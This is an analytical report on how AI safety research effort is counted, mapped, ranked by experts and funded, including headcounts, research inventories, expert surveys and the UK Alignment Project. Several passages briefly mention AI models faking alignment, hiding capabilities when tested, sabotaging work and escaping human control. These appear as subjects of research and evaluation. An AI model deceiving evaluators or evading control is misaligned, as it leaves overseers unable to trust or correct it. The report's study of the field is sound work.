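It is harder to say how much of the resulting research policymakers would use. Counting citations of AI safety research in policy documents would be a start, but there seems to be no published count. It would still miss some influence, because statutes rarely cite papers. California's SB 53, for example, adopted the idea of capability thresholds, which evaluators had proposed two years earlier.

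### How much money implementation receives

The claim that implementation receives less than a tenth as much funding as research comes from the executive summary of Dickens's report. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that commissioned the report, prepared the summary, which attributes the figure to "quick estimates" and shows no calculation. In the main text, Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research versus policy or advocacy, but his impression is that research receives much more.

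The best available numbers measure staff rather than money. They come from Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to produce the American estimate that Segerie cites. Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that failed to secure funding, so he also had an interest in the result. He counted 28 advocates for every 100 governance researchers, well above a tenth, but his figures leave out technical researchers. If the US had more than about 355 full-time technical safety researchers, advocates would number less than a tenth of all researchers. That is plausible, but headcount may be a poor guide to an organisation's budget, especially when its technical staff earn high salaries and use expensive computing.

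BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* adds some support from about 30 interviews, mostly in Britain, with people ranging from think-tank researchers to grassroots campaigners. Interviews can show what work people in the field think is missing, but they can't establish its share of funding.

The figure also depends on what counts as implementation. The summary focuses on drafting laws, briefing policymakers and communicating with the public. A broader definition would include the engineers who install safeguards, the officials who enforce rules and the evaluators who check compliance. Companies and governments pay for much of that work, so adding it could raise the share considerably. The evidence supports the claim that advocacy has far fewer people than research, but not a precise figure of one-tenth.

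Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much to spend on research and how much on advocacy. Research may cost more, and ten good advocates might be enough to promote the work of a hundred researchers. To judge whether advocacy is neglected, funders would need to know which proposals failed because nobody drafted the law or briefed the officials responsible, and which failed because the method wasn't ready.

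## Maps of who works on what

To tell whether advocacy or any other work is neglected, funders need to know how many people already do it. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety work, so researchers have tried to map it from staff pages, published papers and lists of projects.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, such as governance research and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one person.

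McAleese listed organisations and used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each did safety work. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 people. Britain's AISI is the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. Many of the others are university groups or start-ups with fewer than ten people.

The list allows a rough check on the claim that implementation receives less than a tenth as much as research. McAleese classes nine organisations, with 79 staff in total, as advocacy groups. That is about 8% of the number of people doing everything else, which fits the claim if implementation means advocacy. But the list also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. Counting them as implementation too raises the figure to 13%.

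The list is a poor guide to what people work on, because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. The list counts all 40 people it includes from Anthropic as interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one is called Interpretability. Another works on AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. McAleese puts only 11 people in the control category, because the list includes just two organisations that specialise in it.

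Company staff are especially hard to count. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, or about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. McAleese had only 85 at the first three and didn't list xAI. Using Glass.ai's figure instead would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890.

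Much of the difference comes from what counts as safety. McAleese aimed to count people on teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, Anthropic told Mint that the figure of 119 for its own staff was much too low because safety work is part of every key team, but it declined to give a better figure.

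An even broader definition would include people who train finished models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Arb Research estimates their number at more than 500 "in some sense", which would nearly double McAleese's total. The same training also makes a chatbot more useful to customers, so it is unclear how much of it to count as safety work.

McAleese's total is probably too low even by its own criteria. A reader noticed that each new version of the count also raised the figures for earlier years, because it added people who had already been working in the field. The reader suggested that if this continues, the 2025 figure is 50% to 100% too low, which would put the real number between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that a change of method explained some of the increase. The new version uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded,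 so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early figures and makes the growth rate, 21% a year for technical staff, look lower than it was.

In spring 2026 MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's account of the work, gives no totals but describes why staff are hard to count. It is easy to count people twice. One man held senior positions at four organisations, apparently because he had helped to fund them. People can also be missed, and the count does not include the contractor. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A charity for young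 researchers devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk, so it is unclear how many of its staff belong in the total.

The two surveys disagree about how many staff the Chinese body CnAISDA has. McAleese gives it ten, while the contractor writes that it has none because it is a network of experts from existing institutions. Anyone who counts both the network and the institutions may count the same people twice. McAleese's technical list includes only one group that is clearly Chinese, at Peking University. The shortage of Chinese groups is partly real. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has almost no money and that there are few paid jobs outside badly funded PhD programmes.

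### Listing research agendas

Arb Research publishes a yearly inventory of technical safety work. It sorts papers and blog posts into about 70 research agendas, each a body of work with similar methods or aims, or the same leaders. Entries describe how the work is supposed to help, who does it, who funds it and what critics think. For example, the entry on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) lists 18 outputs and an estimated 10 to 50 people working on it.

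*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes how Arb compiled the 2025 edition. The team collected about 3,300 links, mainly by searching for papers with phrases such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract and by following about 120 known researchers. A language model filtered and sorted the links but missed relevant ones, so people went through them again. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

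The inventory shows which problems attract many approaches. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), another page on the site, lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. These figures don't measure effort, because a handful of people or several hundred may work on an agenda.

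Paper counts can mislead too. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities in general but only six on testing for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Developers and governments have good reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret, so a good deal of this work may be unpublished.

The inventory can't show how fast the field is growing either. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb thinks the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have grown to 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from a more thorough search.

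Academics who don't see themselves as part of the AI safety community are easy to miss because they often use different terms, so Arb added "steerability" to its search terms. It also tried "alignment", but had to remove unrelated papers about aligning sequences of data.

Arb admits that it mostly finds "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. It misses ideas that researchers discuss in private documents, and it deliberately leaves out policy and misuse. Small areas can also drop out by accident. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) at first left out a researcher whose work had its own heading the year before, and the editors restored the heading after he pointed this out in a comment. A gap in the inventory is therefore a reason to ask around before concluding that nobody works on that area.

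### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorised 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for technical work that would make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

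| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers | Expected change in company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | Little decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 19 | Little decline |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable in unusual situations and under attack | 10 | Little decline |
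| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | Little decline |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | Build AI in ways that are safer from the start | 2 | Little increase |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms | Build small models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Little increase |
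| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little increase |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some increase |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so their number may reflect one company's history more than the industry's interests.

The zeros depend partly on the search. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work because, for example, a title had none of the safety terms or a first author was from elsewhere. An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a coding error.

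Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some research to themselves, since competitors could copy a method that makes models both safer and more capable, and attackers could study a published defence. For this reason, they think robustness may receive more work than its ten papers suggest. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, is an extreme case. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* estimates that the company has 50 employees. It reports finding only a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants on the company's website, so outsiders can't tell how much safety research the company does.

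### Why companies might avoid some areas

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues considered how each area would benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people.

Interpretability has more mixed effects. Impressive results help a company hire good researchers, and understanding a model makes it easier to improve. If governments require companies to explain their systems' decisions, a company with better tools will comply more easily. But those tools might also make governments more likely to introduce such rules.

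Companies have much less to gain from model organisms. They learn little about making better products from the small models involved. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may also alarm the public and give regulators evidence for stricter rules. If one of its products later causes harm in a similar way, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because the company knew about the danger.

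When several companies' systems cause harm together, it may be unclear who is responsible, so each company has less reason to study multi-agent safety. Safety by design could mean abandoning deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models, and might take many years to produce useful results. Delaney and colleagues concluded that multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms would probably progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

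Some areas may need outside researchers even when companies are active in them. Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should support independent work on evaluations regardless of how much companies did.

A low count of papers doesn't show whether more work in an area would be worthwhile, and Delaney and colleagues were careful not to treat it as a recommendation. An area may be small because it is unpromising. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long worked on the mathematical theory of agents, which they count as safety by design, but moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time.

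### What happened next

The study's data ended more than two years ago, and some of the gaps it found have since narrowed. As expected, companies became more interested in control. According to Arb Research, by 2025 Anthropic had a control team, and a Google DeepMind team worked on both control and tests of alignment. Arb Research also lists an Anthropic project on detecting sabotage by AI agents and an OpenAI paper on monitoring models' reasoning.

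The prediction about model organisms looks too pessimistic. In 2025 Anthropic published work on models that pretend to be aligned, models that act against their own organisation, and a collection of deliberately dishonest models for testing lie detectors. OpenAI studied how misalignment spreads from one kind of behaviour to others. Not all of this would fit Delaney and colleagues' category, but it is clearly more than the single paper they found in 31 months. They had allowed for the possibility that Anthropic would continue this work despite its incentives. OpenAI's work suggests that fear of bad publicity or liability deterred companies less than they thought.

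Multi-agent safety remains a small field. Arb gave it a section for the first time in 2025, and McAleese lists two specialist groups with 11 people between them. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 made multi-agent failures a practical problem, but all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. The weak incentive that Delaney and colleagues described applies more to failures involving several developers' systems.

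Safety by design has received funding from outside the companies. Delaney and colleagues note that ARIA, a British government research agency, put £59 million into a programme seeking mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe enough. McAleese lists only one person at ARIA, presumably because the agency pays other organisations to do the research. A funder who relied on the headcount would badly underestimate the attention this area receives.

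A lot of work relevant to safety can happen outside safety organisations. For example, more than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods, compared with the 67 technical organisations on McAleese's list. Most of the entrants probably don't work on safety full-time, but some of their methods may be useful for it.

Even a popular research area can change direction quickly. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a widely studied method for identifying concepts inside a model, after disappointing results on practical tasks. This change would have been very hard to predict from corporate incentives.

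### The evidence on duplication

Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what companies are doing may pay for the same research twice. Ziosi and Mengesha raised similar concerns. None of them gives an example, so the claim that safety teams often duplicate each other's work is based largely on impressions.

Some overlap between safety teams is likely, because most groups choose their own projects. Suppose 60 teams each choose a project at random from 500 equally attractive ones. There are 1,770 possible pairs of teams, and each pair has a one in 500 chance of choosing the same project, so about three or four pairs would overlap. If the teams chose from only 100 fashionable projects, about 18 pairs would. These numbers are invented, and real teams talk to each other, which should reduce the overlap.

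Arb Research's inventory contains one possible case of duplicated work. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so afterwards. Two 2025 papers, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, had "Inoculation Prompting" in their titles, and both reported that the method works. Two groups are unlikely to choose such an unusual name independently, so they were probably in contact before they published. The overlap looks more like replication than wasted work.

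The parallel versions of Anthropic's filters that Segerie complained about are a clearer problem. The teams that built them presumably knew Anthropic had already done the work, so they needed access to the software rather than a better map of the field.

The maps overlap. *Methodology* lists 18 other reviews, directories and taxonomies of the field. When a researcher posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a reader replied that their group had done something similar the year before and suggested comparing the two. The overlapping headcounts have been useful, because the disagreement between McAleese and Glass.ai shows how much the count depends on the definition of safety work. But MATS gave McAleese some of its data, so similar numbers from MATS's own census would be weaker confirmation than they seem.

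Crowded topics are easier to find than duplicated work. Arb gave evaluations their own top-level section because there were so many, but 34 papers on testing capabilities may all cover different things. To show that two benchmarks duplicate each other, someone would have to run both on the same models and check whether the second adds any new information. They would also have to find out whether the second team knew about the first team's work when it began, which is rarely clear from the papers.

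Surveys of papers may miss some of the worst duplication. If a team spends six months on an idea that fails and doesn't publish the result, another team can easily repeat the work and leave it unpublished too. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which helps to prevent this. Arb also lists inactive agendas, though it can include only those that were made public.

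Lists of planned projects could reveal overlap earlier. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and mentors' research topics from the public lists of four training programmes, including MATS, to see which subjects the field expects its next researchers to work on. Programme organisers could use the same lists to find near-identical projects before anyone starts, and ask the mentors whether they know about each other.

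## Expert rankings and shared research agendas

Counts of people and papers show how much effort a research area receives, but funders also have to judge how much it deserves. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts for that judgement. Their results range from a scored list of research areas to an unranked international agenda.

### Scoring 105 research areas

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate technical safety research for *Expert Survey* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind Delaney and colleagues' study of company papers, published the results. The survey split the field into 105 areas in 20 categories, and each specialist rated areas in the categories they knew.

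Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which O'Brien and colleagues defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a "promise" score out of 25. An area would score 16 if all its raters answered "agree" to both statements.

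| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
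| 5 | Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why oversized neural networks still perform well on new data | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The respondents clearly preferred testing and monitoring to theory. The exact order is much less certain, because the 546 assessments average only about five per area. The top area would have dropped to sixth if one of the three people who judged its importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree".

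Even the better-supported scores are imprecise. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, and they agreed more than the raters of most areas did. If they were a random sample of specialists, the 95% range for the area's score would be about 17 to 22.5, which includes the scores of the top 16 areas. The survey results are precise enough to distinguish agent monitoring from the mathematics of training, but not to show that monitoring should be funded before cyber tests.

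Another 29 areas, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, received too few ratings to be ranked. Hardly any specialists rated these subjects, so a funder who saw only the ranked list might wrongly conclude that specialists considered them unimportant.

The ranking also depends on the assumed budget of $10 million over two years. Only two areas scored higher for importance than access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights. But access control came 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and recommend larger programmes lasting several years. A government with $200 million to spend should therefore start from a different list than a small foundation.

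Average scores can also obscure disagreement. AI architectures that are verifiable and robust by design ranked 45th, based on ratings from twelve people, and had the widest disagreement in the survey. Their middling score averages high ratings from enthusiasts and low ratings from people who saw little value in the area. ARIA, the British agency funding research into mathematical safety proofs, evidently shares the enthusiasts' view.

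O'Brien and colleagues describe their 15 leading areas as those that averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability. But two of the 15 averaged below 4 for tractability, and the areas ranked 16th and 19th meet both conditions but are missing from the list. The error doesn't affect the scores, but it changes which areas a busy reader would notice.

### The Singapore agenda

For the statement on importance, respondents had to assume that somebody would apply the solutions, so the survey can't show where research would go unused. The Singapore Consensus is more helpful on this, although it doesn't score anything.

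A conference in Singapore in April 2025 produced a first agenda for technical safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, after a meeting in May 2026. They included staff from American developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Officials from AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part.

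The organisers drafted the text from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They aimed to keep the points that most researchers agreed on.

The three parts of the 2025 agenda were assessing a system's risks, developing it safely, and controlling it once it is in use. In 2026 the contributors added societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention often fails. For example, researchers can measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, filter dangerous material out of its training data, and monitor its conversations. If all of that fails, a DNA company that screens its orders may still stop the attacker. Resilience includes this screening, incident reporting, and faster repair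 of software flaws.

A note in the 2026 edition regroups the research under seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, mental health and open-weight models. Each entry explains what is at stake and lists the most urgent work. Some also explain what is holding back progress, which would help an official decide whether to write a rule or fund research.

The contributors see image-based abuse mainly as a problem of adoption, so officials could start by requiring companies to use existing filters and detection tools. Key methods are still missing for loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Developers need tests that still work when a model recognises them and hides what it can do. They also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, without a reliable way to check the supervisors, and they lack even basic measures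 of how much AI research is automated. A law that required developers to prove they could keep control would require more than the available methods can deliver, as the EU's watermarking duty did.

In terms of the earlier toy calculation, image-based abuse work mostly needs wider coverage (*c*), while loss-of-control work mostly needs more effective methods (*e*). The division isn't perfect, since open-weight image models still lack durable safeguards and some precautions against runaway agents already exist.

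The contributors report strong agreement on which problems matter, but they did not all agree on how to prioritise them. The note lists more than 30 research directions without ranking them, so it gives little help to a funder who can afford only three.

### Two rankings for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does rank its proposals, for the narrower field of AI security. That field covers protecting AI systems from theft and attack, containing agents that might turn against their developers, and dealing with AI's effects on cybersecurity. The authors are mainly from Irregular, the company that built the tests behind Anthropic's and Google's breaches, and RAND, an American research organisation.

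Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 participants rated the importance of the most promising proposals. Seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Gekker and colleagues then calculated each proposal's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it would take, and how much people were already doing about it. Effort includes money and difficulties such as getting many organisations to cooperate.

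| Place | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | A shared hub of security guidance and tools |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | Incident response plans |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects models and data while chips process them | A risk management framework for AI agents |
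| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI might attack the systems it runs on |

Only two proposals rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: information sharing (second and sixth, respectively) and the risk management framework (tenth and fourth). Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the lists differ because the most cost-effective proposals are basic shared resources that the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult technical research.

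The two lists therefore suit different readers. A small non-profit could build the resource hub but has no way to deter a foreign intelligence service. But if every organisation chose from the cost-effective list, the field might have excellent guidance while model weights remained poorly protected.

The earlier survey partly supports these results. Its respondents also rated confidential computing as very important (4.57) but harder to advance (3.43). They were less enthusiastic about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. It ranked ninth for importance in the security agenda and 54th in the survey. However, Gekker and colleagues wanted proofs that would rule out specific dangerous actions, such as a model sending its own weights elsewhere, while the survey asked about AI systems in general.

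### Ranking the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks risks rather than research. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries according to MIT Sloan (2026), assessed 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late 2030.

The researchers used the Delphi method, with three rounds in late 2025. In each round of a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously with ratings and reasons, read each other's answers, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the written reasons help show when experts disagree only because they understood a question differently. For instance, an expert who rates "power centralization" as minor because she is thinking of market share may change her mind after seeing that others meant control of a government.

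For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put it above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

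These figures are easy to misread. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is far less terrible. According to the study, the different types of harm may not be equivalent, and its percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

The risks also overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The probabilities therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so for 18 risks at 10% and six at 5% would imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

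A funder also can't tell from the top-ranked risks what research to support, because a grave risk may call for a treaty or a liability law rather than another technical project. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race each other and cut corners, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities correspond to several of the testing areas near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' list, but competitive dynamics have no counterpart there because the survey left out governance research.

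### Looking for a gap: multi-agent safety

To find neglected work, a funder can compare an area's expert ranking with the effort it receives. Multi-agent safety looks like a good candidate. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked ways of measuring multi-agent behaviour seventh and multi-agent security eighth, but Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety among the 80 that three leading companies had published.

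The gap shrinks if the funder changes the categories. The search missed Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's tests of cooperation, and counting it means the companies did some relevant work. But research on cooperation also matches other survey entries, such as designing rules and communication for groups of agents, which ranked only 64th. Using a broad definition to count effort and a narrow one to find the rank compares two different things.

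The dates also matter, because Delaney and colleagues' count ended in July 2024, several months before the survey began. McAleese's 2025 headcount lists 604 technical staff, of whom 11 work at two groups that specialise in multi-agent safety. An even split across the survey's 20 categories would put about 30 people in each, so multi-agent safety had roughly a third of an even share, and a highly ranked area might deserve more than an even share.

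Even this comparison is fragile, because McAleese assigned each organisation to one category. If just 19 people at large companies or universities worked on multi-agent safety but were not counted under that heading, the shortfall would disappear. The area may well be neglected, but a funder should ask the main companies about their current teams before committing money.

Without that step, AI control would look as neglected as multi-agent safety. It ranked 15th, and neither field had any papers in the company count. But companies were already setting up control teams, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that staff at Britain's AISI had endorsed the approach.

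A high rank may even reflect an area's popularity with funders. Evaluation methods came 14th, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had already awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. They describe tests of dangerous capabilities as underfunded for their importance, but the survey didn't measure current spending. Its question about an extra $10 million may have led some respondents to consider current spending, since more money usually achieves less in a well-funded area. The security agenda accounts for existing work better by including it in its cost-effectiveness score.

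### Who the experts were

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers used as examples of the 105 areas. About a tenth took part. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. People who choose to rate a subject may be unusually keen on it, especially if they would benefit from new grants. This makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable, which was one of the survey's main findings.

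But self-interest can't fully explain the rankings, because the few respondents who rated the theory of deep learning had chosen it as a subject they knew, and they still ranked it at the bottom.

Commercial interests are a more obvious concern in the security agenda. Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. One author also co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured these businesses. Scoring by outside experts is a further safeguard, but they could only score the proposals that reached them.

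Agreement between the lists is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore agenda and an author of the Delphi study. Many of that study's authors also served as its experts. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote the security agenda and advised on the 2025 survey.

### Agreement and age

Some of the agreement on the Singapore agenda may come from its broad wording. Chinese and American companies can both support "shared incident reporting" without deciding what to report, to whom or how quickly. Those details caused much of the trouble after the 2026 agent incidents. The security agenda's call for "public-private partnerships" is easy to support for the same reason.

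Broad wording is still useful when competitors need a starting point. The Singapore contributors identify subjects on which rivals lose little by sharing information, and compare them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. They also make some specific requests, such as methods that remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models and tests showing that nobody can easily train it back in. A research team could work on that request and later check whether it had succeeded.

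Rankings also become outdated quickly. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research received too few ratings to appear in the 2025 survey. By the following year, the Singapore contributors called for ways to measure that automation because developers had begun using AI throughout their research. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the field had changed before they published, and suggest keeping a survey permanently open.

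Their fourth-ranked area, monitoring AI agents, looks better in hindsight. It was very relevant to the Hugging Face attack, although more research wouldn't by itself have made OpenAI switch on the monitors it already had.

Frequent updates also take up experts' limited time, and separate groups may ask them for similar lists. In April 2026, three months before the security agenda came out, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) brought specialists together for two days to inform a research agenda on much the same subject.

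### Whether money followed

None of these groups controls the budgets it hopes to influence. In the summary of its *Expert Survey*, IAPS urges Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising areas directly. It also suggests that the government could name research gaps as official priorities, which would cost little and might attract other funders.

There is little public evidence that any of the rankings has changed what a funder supports. Three of the four publications described here date from mid-2026, so it is too early to expect much from them. The 2025 survey has had more time, but its effect would be hard to separate from funders' existing priorities. For example, Open Philanthropy had offered $40 million for 21 areas of safety research, including ways to find out whether models hide dangerous behaviour. Survey respondents ranked a closely related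 area sixth, but the call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before IAPS published the survey, so the ranking can't have prompted it.

The survey's cut-off could be used to test whether the survey influenced funding. The areas ranked 15th and 16th both scored 17, but only the 15th appeared in the main list of promising areas. If the areas just inside that list later gained much more funding than those just outside it, the publicity would be a likely reason. Because so few areas are near the cut-off, only a large difference would be convincing.

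The lists may have more influence on people choosing what to work on. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a forum post, describes how a policy organisation such as RAND might identify an objective, a technical company such as Irregular might turn it into a usable product, and others might adopt the product through sales, industry standards, open-source software or regulation. The post identifies a shortage of people with the right experience, including in security, as the main obstacle. A ranking could help by directing a security engineer to a suitable problem, even if no funder reads it.

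## Common funding, central plans and independent bets

The experts who rank research areas rarely have money to give out. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a common fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Governments, companies and philanthropists support it, and AISI runs the selection of projects.

### The Alignment Project

The fund began with just over £15 million from backers that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft had joined (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Some partners supported research in their own country. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million, and four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks,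 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, which are to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. AISI arranged the agenda by academic discipline so that a cryptographer or a cognitive scientist could find questions to work on. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". That makes the fund useful for balance, because the specialists in the 2025 survey preferred testing and monitoring to theory. AISI warns applicants that the most detailed parts of the agenda aren't necessarily the most important, because the detail mostly reflects earlier work by its staff and collaborators.

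UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team ability. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. Sixty projects won funding, about 7.5% of applications.

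UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. It also offers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and advice from AISI researchers. AISI normally pays monthly for completed work, once the team has reported on its milestones. This protects public money, but a small group without savings may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

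The projects vary widely. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. He may have had no part in the award, but the overlap shows how few senior experts there are to judge this work.

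By August 2026 AISI had listed no results from the projects, which was unsurprising six months after the awards. It had promised a second round for that summer but now said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### How a funder fills a gap

In an open call, AISI can fund only what people propose, though it can influence proposals through its agenda and the four weeks of revision.

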